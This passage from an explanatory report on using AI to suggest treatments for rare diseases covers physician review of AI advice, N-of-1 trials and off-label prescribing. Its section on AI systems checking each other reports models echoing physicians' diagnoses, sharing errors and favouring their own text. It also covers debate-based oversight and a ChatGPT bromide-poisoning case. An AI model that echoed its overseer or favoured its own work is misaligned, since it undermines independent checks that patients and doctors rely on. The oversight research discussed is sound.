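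In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians took the correct advice 110 times and rejected it 61 times. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. The physicians kept their correct answer 31 times and gave it up 17 times. They rejected correct advice and accepted wrong advice at about the same rate, a little over a third of the time.

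We can treat this kind of review as a test and calculate its positive predictive value (PPV). The physicians accepted 64.3% of the correct advice and 35.4% of the wrong advice. If only 5% of an AI's treatment suggestions were right, then:

PPV = (0.05 × 0.643) / (0.05 × 0.643 + 0.95 × 0.354) ≈ 9%

Review at this standard would raise the share of right suggestions from 5% to 9%. Doctors may be more sceptical of an untried drug than of an answer to a dermatology question, so review might do better than this. But the physicians who resisted CORA's errors had already worked out the right answer, and a doctor reviewing an untested treatment has no such answer to compare it with.

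Some studies report much lower rates of harm, partly because they use a different denominator. The 17 correct answers that physicians gave up were 35% of the cases where this could happen, but 2.3% of all decisions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI assistance in which doctors' adoption of wrong AI output caused harm in 0.2% of all observations. A figure that low could mean the doctors caught most errors or the AI made few.

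Doctors can also agree with a wrong AI without deferring to it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the AI's help, compared with 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not. The study was too small to rule out chance as the cause of this difference, and one author works for the company that makes the AI. But the 38.8% shows that the same cases can mislead both doctors and AI systems, and a doctor is unlikely to catch an error that she would have made herself.

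There is less evidence from real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between physicians' notes written with a chatbot's help and those written without it. This suggests that physicians were not simply copying the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

Adding a human reviewer can make decisions worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, in medicine and elsewhere, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Working together improved on both when people were better than the AI, but human involvement usually reduced the AI's accuracy when the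 AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues discuss experiments on two tasks in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People alone identified 81% of birds correctly, and 90% with the AI's help. In the other task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. Nobody has measured how well either doctors or AI systems judge treatments for very rare diseases.

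### Whether doctors need to know why

The FDA's fourth criterion assumes that doctors make better decisions when they can see the basis for a recommendation. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, explanations made no significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not prevent this.

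Physicians could reasonably trust a CORA answer when a source it cited supported it, but apparent support seems also to have led some to give up correct answers of their own. CORA was right 93% of the time when physicians judged that at least one source supported its answer, and 66% of the time when they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and a source seemed to support it, physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and because Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, harder questions may explain some of the difference.

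An AI's explanations may help more when people find out afterwards whether it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 of 74 had given participants this feedback. When people received explanations but no feedback, humans and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the combination did 0.3 better, although the uncertainty range included no benefit. No study had varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. If feedback does matter, learning is difficult in rare diseases, because a doctor may see one patient with the condition in a career and wait years to find out whether a drug helped.

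Some philosophers and doctors think that medicine should not insist on explanations at all. London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), argues that doctors have always used treatments they could not explain. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and researchers still cannot say why lithium stabilises mood. Theories about how a treatment works are often wrong, so London puts more trust in rigorous testing. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents one reply, that test results for an AI are less likely to hold in new settings than those for a drug. An AI that performs well in one hospital can do badly in another in the same city because the patients or the data are different.

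Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) also doubt the value of explanations, at least for single decisions. Many explanation methods use a second algorithm to estimate which parts of the input influenced the output. On a scan, this might highlight a patch over the kidney. The doctor cannot tell whether the AI responded to the kidney or to something irrelevant in the same place, so she relies on intuition. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* responds that this is mainly a problem with images. If an explanation points to a patient's glucose level, a doctor understands it and can consider whether it makes sense.

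Drug suggestions from a knowledge graph are closer to the glucose example. A specialist who checks the links behind a TxGNN prediction may find a false one, which is a good reason to reject the suggestion. But the drug may still fail even if every link is true.

Others argue that patients are owed reasons even if those reasons don't improve accuracy. *“Just” accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure for deciding who gets scarce medical resources requires an explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues more broadly that physicians should avoid simply following advice they cannot explain. But *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the debate, also found authors who would accept unexplained advice when a patient has no alternative.

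These positions differ less when nobody has tested the treatment. London defends treatments that have passed rigorous tests, so his argument does not support relying on an AI's untested suggestion. It would support testing the drug without waiting to understand the mechanism. If Ghassemi and colleagues are right, an explanation from the model cannot make up for the missing tests, and the doctor needs other evidence, such as the blood results in the Castleman case.

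A doctor who owes a patient reasons for trying an untested drug can honestly explain what else they have tried, what the laboratory found and what nobody knows. The AI's top ranking is a poor reason unless she also knows how often its top-ranked drugs work. Having no alternative can justify trying an untested drug, but it does not make the drug more likely to work.

### Using AI systems to check each other

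If doctors lack the time or knowledge to check an AI's advice, another AI might do it for them. The simplest arrangement is a second opinion, whose value depends on whether it is independent. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 with 70 US physicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Physicians who saw the AI's analysis of a fictional case before giving their own scored 85%, those who gave theirs first scored 82%, and those with conventional resources scored 75%.

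The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but it tended to repeat what the physicians had told it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A physician might take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is largely repeating the physician's own diagnoses. To avoid this, the AI should receive the case without the physician's answer.

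The same problem arises between AI systems. Suppose an AI reviewer is as accurate as the cell test in the earlier example. It approves 80% of the good treatments (40) and 10% of the useless ones (95), so 30% of the treatments it approves would help. If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, 32 good treatments and about 10 useless ones pass both reviews, and 77% of these would help. But if the second reviewer repeats half of the first one's false approvals, 32 good treatments and about 48 useless ones pass both reviews, and only 40% would help.

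Different language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Models can also be biased towards their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models can recognise text they have written and rate it more favourably.

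Medical models can also make the same errors because they learn from much the same literature and so miss the same unpublished failures. A second model is most useful when it has access to different evidence, such as unpublished results or patient records.

Scalable oversight is a field of research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. One of its main proposals is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. Researchers hope that judges can spot a flaw in an argument more easily once an opponent has pointed it out. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The judges could see which of the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer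 88% of the time, compared with 60% without the debaters' help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Debate seems to help most when one side has information that the judge lacks. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, again found that debate helped AI judges that could not see the text. When the judges had the same information as the debaters, debate was not consistently better than letting the judges answer alone.

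A debate about aprepitant for CLIFAHDD might therefore help reviewers check the reasoning. One AI could cite the laboratory results, and the other could point out that the dose was unrealistic or that the cells were unlike those in a patient's brain. But the debaters in the story experiment could quote a text that contained the answer. No such text exists for whether aprepitant helps these children, so the more convincing side could be wrong.

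An AI can also refuse to answer, or ask a human for more information, when it lacks evidence. *From principles to practice* suggests that this may be safer than producing a fluent answer from incomplete facts. But this could leave many questions unanswered. CORA searches its library up to three times, and it judged that it had found enough evidence for only 45% of nearly 5,000 dermatology questions. If it had refused to answer the rest, more than half would have gone unanswered. An AI that applied a similar standard to treatments for ultra-rare diseases might hardly ever suggest one. It would be more useful if it could suggest a drug as worth investigating while making clear that it had no evidence from patients.

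### A case with no reviewer

In August 2025, doctors in Seattle published a report on a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself after consulting ChatGPT. He worried about the health effects of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. According to the doctors' account, quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*, he had read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". He bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

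A man arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he was seeing and hearing things that were not there. A blood test seemed to show too much chloride, but the doctors worked out that bromide was interfering with the test. His bromide level was about 230 times the normal range, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

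BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors could not see the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not tell exactly what he asked or whether it warned him. When they asked ChatGPT a similar question, it also suggested bromide and gave no health warning. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of service, which state that its products are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

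This error was much easier to catch than a wrong suggestion for an untreated disease. Bromide was once a common sedative, and in the early twentieth century it accounted for about 8% of admissions to psychiatric hospitals. A pharmacist could have looked up the danger in a few minutes. The man had studied nutrition at college but did not recognise the risk, and nobody checked the plan before he tried it.

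## Trials in a single patient

An expert can reject an AI's suggestion because the dose is dangerous or the biology is wrong, but cannot determine from existing evidence alone whether an untested drug will help a particular patient. For some diseases, the patient's doctors can find out with an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient alternates in random order between the drug and a comparison, usually a placebo. *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025) dates the idea to 1953 and counts more than 2,000 patients in published trials since then.

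Doctors informally test a drug in a single patient whenever they prescribe it and ask a month later how it went. But regression toward the mean and the patient's expectations can both make an ineffective drug seem to work. An N-of-1 trial guards against this with randomisation and blinding. It can show that a drug works for one patient, but not how often it would work for others.

### How doctors run one

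Suppose a girl with a rare genetic epilepsy has about 12 seizures a week, and an AI suggests an existing drug that might help. Her doctors first record her seizures for several weeks while she takes her usual medicines. This baseline shows whether her condition is stable and how long each treatment period must last for a real change to stand out from ordinary good and bad weeks.

Before they have results, the doctors also choose the main outcome, such as seizures per week, and write down how they will analyse it. Otherwise, they could pick whichever measure happened to improve. *The development of a set of key points to aid clinicians* (Chatters, Hawksworth and colleagues, 2024) recommends combining patients' own reports with more objective measures where possible, especially when the treatment is expensive or risky.

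The trial consists of pairs of treatment periods. In each pair, the girl takes the drug for one period and a placebo for the other, and a computer picks the order at random. The random order matters because her seizures might become less frequent as she grows. If she always took the placebo first, that improvement would look like an effect of the drug.

Between periods she has a washout, when she takes neither the drug nor the placebo, so the drug can leave her body. She keeps taking her usual antiseizure medicines throughout. A pharmacist prepares capsules that look the same and keeps the randomisation list, so the girl, her parents and her doctors do not know which she is taking. If the hospital cannot provide a placebo, someone who does not know her treatment can still score her seizure diary or brain recordings, which removes some of the bias.

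Finally, the doctors agree on when to stop. They might end the trial early if her seizures increase by half or she has a serious side effect. They can also look at the results after each pair and stop once the answer is clear enough.

A crossover trial, like the one of clonazepam for ARID1B mutations, also gives each patient both treatments, but mainly to estimate the average effect in a group. An N-of-1 trial aims to measure the effect in each patient, as Chatters and colleagues explain. This usually takes several pairs of treatment periods, because a single good month on a drug could be luck.

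### Which patients and drugs are suitable

For a trial in a single patient, the disease needs to be chronic and stable, with symptoms frequent enough to measure. The drug needs to start working quickly and stop working soon after the patient stops taking it. Epilepsy, chronic pain and muscle stiffness can all meet these conditions.

A disease that gets steadily worse does not suit a single-patient trial, because the patient's later periods are not comparable with the earlier ones. If symptoms appear only a few times a year, each period would have to last many months. Some treatments are also unsuitable because their benefits cannot be reversed, such as one-time genetic treatments, which doctors cannot withdraw.

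These conditions would rule out N-of-1 trials of some of the best-known AI suggestions. Once the man with Castleman disease had recovered on adalimumab, swapping the drug for a placebo to see whether he relapsed could have killed him. Jorie Kraus learned to walk while taking clonazepam, and a child who has learned to walk will not lose that ability during a month on placebo. Her doctors could use such a trial for a symptom that comes and goes, such as poor sleep, but not for the milestones that made her case striking.

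### How many pairs are enough

If a drug does nothing, the period on the drug has a probability of one half of going better than the other period in its pair. The probability that this happens in all k pairs is 1/2^k, which is the smallest one-sided p-value that counting the pairs favouring the drug can give. It is 0.063 for four pairs and 0.031 for five, so a trial analysed this way needs at least five pairs to get below the usual 5% level, and with only five, every pair must favour the drug. With four-week periods and one-week washouts, five pairs take 49 weeks.

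Whether five wins in a row should convince a doctor also depends on how often the AI's suggestions work. Suppose 5% of them work, and an effective drug wins each pair 90% of the time. An effective drug then has a 59% chance of winning five pairs in a row, compared with 3.1% for a useless drug. By the formula for positive predictive value, about half of the drugs that win five in a row would work, compared with 23% of those that win three in a row. If 30% of the AI's suggestions worked, 89% of the drugs that win five in a row would work.

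Counting wins ignores how large they are. Suppose the girl with epilepsy completes four pairs, and her weekly seizures on the drug differ from those on placebo by −11, −3, −3 and +1. The drug wins three pairs out of four, and a useless drug would do at least as well 31% of the time. The average difference is −4, and the standard deviation (SD) of the four differences is about 5. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is 5/√4 = 2.5. A paired t-test takes the sizes into account and gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.1. This is stronger evidence than the win count provides, but it is still weak, even though the average drop is a third of her usual weekly seizures.

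### When one measurement affects the next

If the girl has a bad Monday, she is more likely to have a bad Tuesday, perhaps because she has a cold or slept badly. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and it means that 28 daily counts hold less information than 28 independent ones. If neighbouring days have a correlation of 0.5 and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, 28 days hold about as much information as nine independent days. An analyst who treated each day as independent could mistake one long cold during a placebo period for strong evidence that the drug works.

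De Carvalho and colleagues cite a systematic review in which 83.8% of published medical N-of-1 trials failed to account for autocorrelation. One remedy is to average the measurements within each period, but four pairs of periods then yield only eight numbers. Another is to model the day-to-day pattern, though some of these models need at least 50 measurements.

The choice of statistical model can also change the answer. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) describes a trial of whether a short night's sleep raises blood sugar the next day. Two researchers tested themselves, and one of them provided enough data to analyse. That person went through eight three-day periods, some of which began with no more than four hours' sleep, and wore a monitor that recorded blood sugar about every 14 minutes. This produced thousands of readings, but they did not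 make up for having only eight periods to compare. In the original analysis, blood sugar rose slightly after short nights (p = 0.023). After the researchers adjusted the model, other factors explained most of the variation and the effect of sleep was no longer detectable (p = 0.66).

Carry-over happens when the effects of one treatment last into the next period. If the girl's drug still works during her placebo weeks, it will look less effective than it is. If stopping the drug suddenly causes withdrawal seizures, they will occur in the placebo weeks and make a useless drug look protective. Doctors can reduce both problems by lowering the dose gradually, lengthening the washout, or leaving the first days of each period out of the analysis.

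### How an AI's prediction could bias the result

A Bayesian analysis combines the results of a trial with what the doctors believed beforehand. They express that belief as a prior distribution. Suppose the girl's doctors think that the drug is as likely to increase her seizures as to reduce them, and that its true effect is probably within three seizures a week of zero. They could use a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and an SD of 3. The analysis then weights the prior and the trial by their precision, which is one divided by the square of the SD or standard error:

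updated estimate = (prior mean / prior SD² + trial mean / SE²) / (1 / prior SD² + 1 / SE²)

The prior's precision is 1/9 = 0.111, and the trial's is 1/2.5² = 0.160. The updated estimate is (0 − 0.64) / 0.271 = −2.4, with an SD of 1/√0.271 = 1.9. The estimated effect has shrunk from four fewer seizures a week to 2.4 fewer, and there is about an 89% chance that the drug reduces her seizures at all. That probability is slightly too high, because the calculation treats the SD of the differences as known, although it is only roughly estimated from four pairs.

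Now suppose the prior comes from an AI that predicts five fewer seizures a week. The table shows analyses of the same four pairs under different priors.

| Prior | Updated estimate (seizures a week) | Chance of any reduction | Chance of at least two fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (flat) | −4.0 | 95% | 79% |
| Neutral: mean 0, SD 3 | −2.4 | 89% | 57% |
| AI prediction: mean −5, SD 3 | −4.4 | 99% | 90% |
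| Confident AI prediction: mean −5, SD 1 | −4.9 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

If the doctors had decided to prescribe the drug once there was an 80% chance that it reduced seizures by at least two a week, they would stop the trial under either of the AI's priors but continue it under the others.

The bias is easier to see when the drug fails. If the trial had found no difference between drug and placebo, the calculated chance that the drug helps would still be 86% with the AI's less confident prior. With the confident prior, the calculated chance of benefit would still be above 99.9% even if the girl had four more seizures a week on the drug.

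The trial is meant to check the AI's prediction, so it makes little sense to count that prediction as evidence. An AI is most likely to have overestimated the benefits of the drugs it ranks highest, because an error in a drug's favour can push it up the list. Doctors could analyse the trial first with a neutral prior and then with one based on the AI's prediction. If the two analyses lead to different decisions, the patient needs more pairs of treatment periods.

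### Pooling trials from several patients

Trials in other patients with the same disease are a better source for a prior. Researchers can pool them in a hierarchical model, which assumes that true treatment effects vary between patients around a group average. The model estimates the average and the variation from everyone's data, then pulls each patient's estimate toward the average. The pull is stronger when a patient's own data are noisy or when patients respond alike.

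Suppose that other children with the girl's mutation have three fewer seizures a week on the drug, on average, and that their true effects have an SD of 2. Her result, with its standard error of 2.5, gets a weight of 2² / (2² + 2.5²) = 0.39, so her estimate moves from −4 to −3.4. A child whose trial showed no change would get an estimate of −1.8. This adjustment is sensible if the children respond alike, but it could hide that the drug does nothing for one of them.

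Dutch researchers pooled N-of-1 trials of mexiletine, an old heart-rhythm drug, and checked the result against a conventional trial. Doctors had long used mexiletine for nondystrophic myotonia, a group of rare inherited diseases in which muscles are slow to relax. In 2006, the Dutch health insurance board decided to stop paying for it because a review had not found two independent, high-quality trials, and many patients had to give it up. An international team then ran a crossover trial, published in 2012 as *Mexiletine for symptoms and signs of myotonia in nondystrophic myotonia* (Statland, Bundy and colleagues). Stunnenberg, Woertman and colleagues planned their N-of-1 trials with a similar treatment regimen, similar entry criteria and the same main outcome so that they could compare the two designs in *Combined N-of-1 trials to investigate mexiletine in non-dystrophic myotonia* (2015).

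Each pair of periods took 11 weeks: four on one treatment, one for washout, four on the other treatment and two for analysis. In the last two weeks of each period, patients phoned an automated diary every day and rated their stiffness from 1 to 9. The researchers counted a reduction of more than 0.75 points as meaningful. After each pair, a blinded statistician calculated the probability that the patient's benefit was that large. If the probability was at least 80%, the patient was to leave the trial and start regular treatment. If it was 20% or less, the patient was to leave without starting treatment. Anyone in between was to continue, up to four pairs in total.

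The statistician used a flat prior for these decisions because the researchers wanted to base the advice on the patient's own data. Even so, an 80% threshold is lenient, because up to one in five patients who just reach it would get no meaningful benefit.

*Effect of Mexiletine on Muscle Stiffness in Patients With Nondystrophic Myotonia* reports that 30 patients enrolled, 27 finished, and 24 of those who finished had a meaningful benefit. The typical stiffness score was 5.56 on placebo and 2.50 on mexiletine. The researchers also reanalysed the data by conventional methods and found a difference of 3.12 points, close to the 2.69 points in the earlier trial. Stunnenberg (2019), in *Effect of mexiletine on muscle stiffness in nondystrophic myotonia*, puts the number of patients needed at 11, compared with 57 for the conventional trial.

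This was an easy test for the method, because the effect was about four times the smallest meaningful effect. The blinding may also have failed. Mexiletine caused stomach upset in 21 of the 30 patients and the placebo in only one, so many patients could probably guess which they were taking. Statland (2012) reported a similar concern about the conventional trial, and two trials with the same weakness can produce similar results that both exaggerate the effect. That trial's result is also an uncertain benchmark, since the difference was 1.68 points in its first period and 3.68 in its second.

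But expectation is unlikely to explain the whole effect. In the conventional trial, patients on mexiletine took 0.16 seconds to relax their hands after a grip, compared with 0.49 seconds on placebo. Doctors now use mexiletine as the first-line treatment, and *Treatment updates in myotonic disorders* describes its benefit as well established.

Carrozzo, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *Two‐Arm Crossover Randomized Controlled Trial Versus Meta‐Analysis of N‐of‐1 Studies*, used simulations to estimate how much pooling single-patient trials could reduce the number of participants needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a small effect, the pooled trials needed about 60 people who each completed three pairs of treatment periods, or 80 if there was some carry-over between periods. A crossover trial with one pair per person needed about 300 people, and a trial that gave each person only one treatment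 needed 600 to 840.

This design needs fewer participants partly because each one completes more periods. Sixty people with six periods each complete 360 periods, compared with 600 in the crossover trial. Carrozzo and colleagues also assumed that the treatment worked equally well for everyone and that there was no autocorrelation. Patients with rare diseases often differ greatly, so the real reduction would probably be smaller. Even 60 participants is more than the number of people ever reported with CLIFAHDD.

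### Symptoms that come from taking a tablet

An N-of-1 trial can also test whether a drug is causing harm. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) describes SAMSON, a British trial that enrolled 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects such as muscle pain. Each person received 12 bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained a statin, four a placebo, and four were empty. Participants rated their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app.

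The average score was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 in placebo months and 16.3 in statin months. People felt worse when they took tablets, but it made little difference whether the tablets contained a statin. This is the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a treatment to harm them develop real symptoms. Howard and colleagues measured it as a ratio:

nocebo ratio = (placebo score − no-tablet score) / (statin score − no-tablet score)

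The result was 0.90, so about 90% of the extra symptoms on statins also appeared on placebo. Without the months of empty bottles, the researchers could not have told whether the tablets were causing symptoms or whether people had the same aches all the time.

The participants had understandable reasons to blame statins for their symptoms, which fell by more than half within three days on 50% of the occasions when they stopped taking them. But the same happened on 60% of the occasions when they stopped the placebo. Parents of a child on an AI-suggested drug could be misled in the same way. If they see her improve when she starts the drug and get worse when she stops, their expectations may be causing the pattern. Repeating the experiment without a placebo would not help, because the expectations would remain.

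Six months after the trial, 30 of the 60 participants were taking statins again. That is encouraging, but the trial had no comparison group, so we don't know how many would have restarted anyway. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* (Howard, Wood and Francis, 2022) concludes that SAMSON and a similar trial, StatinWISE, support a significant nocebo effect.

SAMSON was much less informative about individuals. The researchers had planned to calculate a nocebo ratio for each participant, but some people had almost the same symptoms on statins as on no tablets, which meant dividing by a number close to zero. The individual ratios averaged 2.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −62 to 67, so the researchers pooled everyone's scores before calculating the ratio. The pooled result does not rule out that a few participants really were sensitive to statins, and it applies only to one statin at one dose.

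### A careful trial may not improve care

The PREEMPT trial tested whether taking part in an N-of-1 trial makes patients better off. In *Effect of Mobile Device–Supported Single-Patient Multi-crossover Trials*, Kravitz, Schmid and colleagues randomly assigned 215 people with chronic muscle or joint pain to an N-of-1 trial or to usual care. Those in the N-of-1 group chose two pain treatments with their doctors and alternated between them. A phone app reminded them what to take and collected their reports of pain and side effects.

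After six months, both groups had improved. Pain interfered with daily life slightly less in the N-of-1 group, by 1.36 points on a scale from 41 to 78. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.91 points better to 0.19 points worse, so the difference could be due to chance. The N-of-1 group reported more shared decision-making about medicines but did no better on the other secondary outcomes. The patients nevertheless liked the approach, and 88% said the app could help people like them.

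The gain may have been small because patients were choosing between treatments they could have had anyway. If two painkillers work about equally well, finding the slightly better one changes little. Patients also have to act on the result. *Chronic pain treatment preferences change following participation in N-of-1 trials* analysed the 87 people who finished their trials and completed the questionnaires, and found that their preferences did not always change in the expected direction.

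A trial could matter more to someone with an untreated rare disease, because their only alternative to the candidate drug is no treatment. Even a negative result would spare them years of side effects from a drug that doesn't work.

### Using an AI to choose what to test

Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions* using an AI model trained on data from many people to rank possible treatments, then testing the leading candidates in the individual patient with an N-of-1 trial. They argue that the model cannot replace the trial, because patterns in a population do not reveal how one person will respond. They cite Chekroud and colleagues' study of models that predicted how people with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models predicted fairly well within the trial that supplied their data (an AUROC above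 0.70), but did no better than chance in other trials of the same treatments.

To show how the combination would work, Konigorski and colleagues invent a patient called Alice, who has 12 migraine days a month. The model estimates the probability that each of four options is the best one for her. Regular sleep (32%) and magnesium (30%) exceed the 25% threshold for entering the trial, while cutting down on caffeine (23%) and the drug propranolol (15%) fall below it. Alice then spends 12 weeks alternating between magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo in two-week periods. The model's estimate for the population serves as the prior, and her results update it. In the example, the updated estimate gives a 90% chance that magnesium prevents at least two migraine days a month for her, and a 70% chance that regular sleep does.

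The trial would add less evidence than those figures suggest. Alice tries each option only twice. If none of them made any difference, magnesium would still have a one-in-nine chance of coming out best both times. A final figure of 90% could therefore depend heavily on the model's prior. The trial also can't blind Alice to her bedtime. It would be safer to let the model choose the candidates and then test them with a neutral prior and more periods.

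Konigorski and colleagues acknowledge that a model has little or no data from which to learn about rare diseases. Their rules for testing treatments depend on risk. Patients could test supplements and lifestyle changes with little supervision, while common medicines would need a clinician's oversight. High-risk treatments, such as surgery and chemotherapy, would require evidence from a randomised controlled trial. This last requirement would exclude high-risk treatments altogether for ultra-rare diseases.

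Researchers have tried parts of the proposal. SAMSON and PREEMPT used phone apps to collect daily reports, and De Carvalho and colleagues describe two digital platforms, StudyU and StudyMe, for running N-of-1 trials. The clonazepam trial for ARID1B mutations followed a similar sequence, but with mouse experiments instead of an AI.

### A blueprint for genetic epilepsies

In *Blueprint for clinical N-of-1 strategies* (Defelippe, Brilstra and colleagues, 2025), European epilepsy specialists set out how hospitals could make such trials part of ordinary care. They focus on epilepsies caused by a single gene, which account for about 25–40% of those that begin in infancy or early childhood. Doctors often treat these patients with drugs that are approved for other conditions but might correct the effects of the mutation. They then decide whether to continue treatment based on what the family reports,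 usually without a fixed plan for measuring the results.

Under the blueprint, a patient qualifies if the licensed treatments have failed or are unsuitable and the patient has at least two seizures a week on different days. Someone with fewer seizures can take part if another symptom, such as difficult behaviour, can change measurably over a short time. Patients who have recently changed treatment must first be stable for at least two months. The drug should take effect within about two to four weeks and wear off quickly. Drugs that take more than four to six weeks to build up or taper off are unsuitable.

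As a rule of thumb, each period should last at least three times the longest gap between the patient's seizures. A patient whose longest gap is four days needs periods of at least 12 days. If seizures occur at random, a seizure-free stretch three times as long as the average gap happens by luck about 5% of the time. The longest gap is longer than the average, so a period set by this rule is even less likely to be seizure-free by luck.

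Defelippe and colleagues recommend at least two pairs and prefer a placebo to another active drug as the comparison. If two active drugs give the same result, the doctors cannot tell whether both work or neither does. The family and doctors agree in advance on reasons to stop the trial, such as a 50% increase in seizures, a new pattern of seizure clusters or a severe side effect. The trial should also end if the family fills in the diary on fewer than 80% of days. It can end early if the drug is clearly working.

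Two pairs may be enough for a patient with many seizures and a large response, but not for one whose seizures vary widely from week to week. *Continuous outcome estimation in N-of-1 trials* found that analysing the data continuously could have shortened two of the trials it examined by 9.5% to 35%.

An AI's suggestion could enter this process, but a high score would not be enough. Defelippe and colleagues require laboratory results or a known mechanism to show that the drug could at least partly reverse the mutation's effects. A panel that includes a geneticist, a pharmacologist, a neurologist and an expert in trial methods then weighs the benefits and risks. This review helps to raise the share of effective drugs among those tested, which matters because many ineffective drugs can pass a short N-of-1 trial.

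Experts disagree about how much further oversight these trials need. De Carvalho and colleagues list approval by a research ethics committee as a standard step. Defelippe and colleagues argue that research rules impose disproportionate costs and delays when the aim is to improve one patient's care. They propose that the hospital approve a master protocol as a way of improving care, and that a trial be treated as research if its purpose is to produce general knowledge. Their proposal seems reasonable for a licensed drug whose risks are well known. But a hospital that tried one AI's suggestions in patient after patient to find out how often the AI was right would be doing research.

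The University Medical Center in Utrecht plans to use the blueprint as its master protocol. Defelippe and colleagues illustrate it with a patient who might benefit from memantine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, but they note that doctors have run few N-of-1 trials in epilepsy. With patients' consent, hospitals could use each trial's results to set the prior for the next patient. Those priors will be too optimistic if hospitals leave out trials that failed or ended early.

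## Prescribing outside the approved use

A doctor can prescribe a drug that an AI has suggested without running an N-of-1 trial if the drug is already on sale for another condition. This is called off-label prescribing, because the use is outside those the drug's approval covers. Jorie Kraus's clonazepam was off-label, and so was the adalimumab that the man with Castleman disease took. MATRIX searches existing drugs, so almost any new use it proposes would also be off-label.

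### What governs off-label prescribing

In the US, the FDA decides which drugs companies may sell and what they may claim about them. It does not regulate the practice of medicine, so a doctor may lawfully prescribe a drug for a use that the FDA has never assessed. Patients often need this freedom, as Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe (2025) point out in *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*. Researchers have historically left children and pregnant women out of trials, some patients do not respond to the approved treatments, and some diseases have none. In cancer, an estimated 50–75% of treatments are off-label, according to *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses*.

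The doctor must still obtain the patient's consent and meet professional standards. If the drug harms the patient, a court can ask whether a competent doctor in the same specialty might have made the same choice. Published studies, guidelines and the agreement of colleagues help the doctor's defence, which is one reason to take an unusual case to a board of specialists. Some hospitals also require doctors to get permission for off-label prescriptions. *Outcomes of off-label drug uses in hospitals* describes five public hospitals in Spain where doctors sent their requests to the pharmacy, and medical directors decided whether to authorise them.

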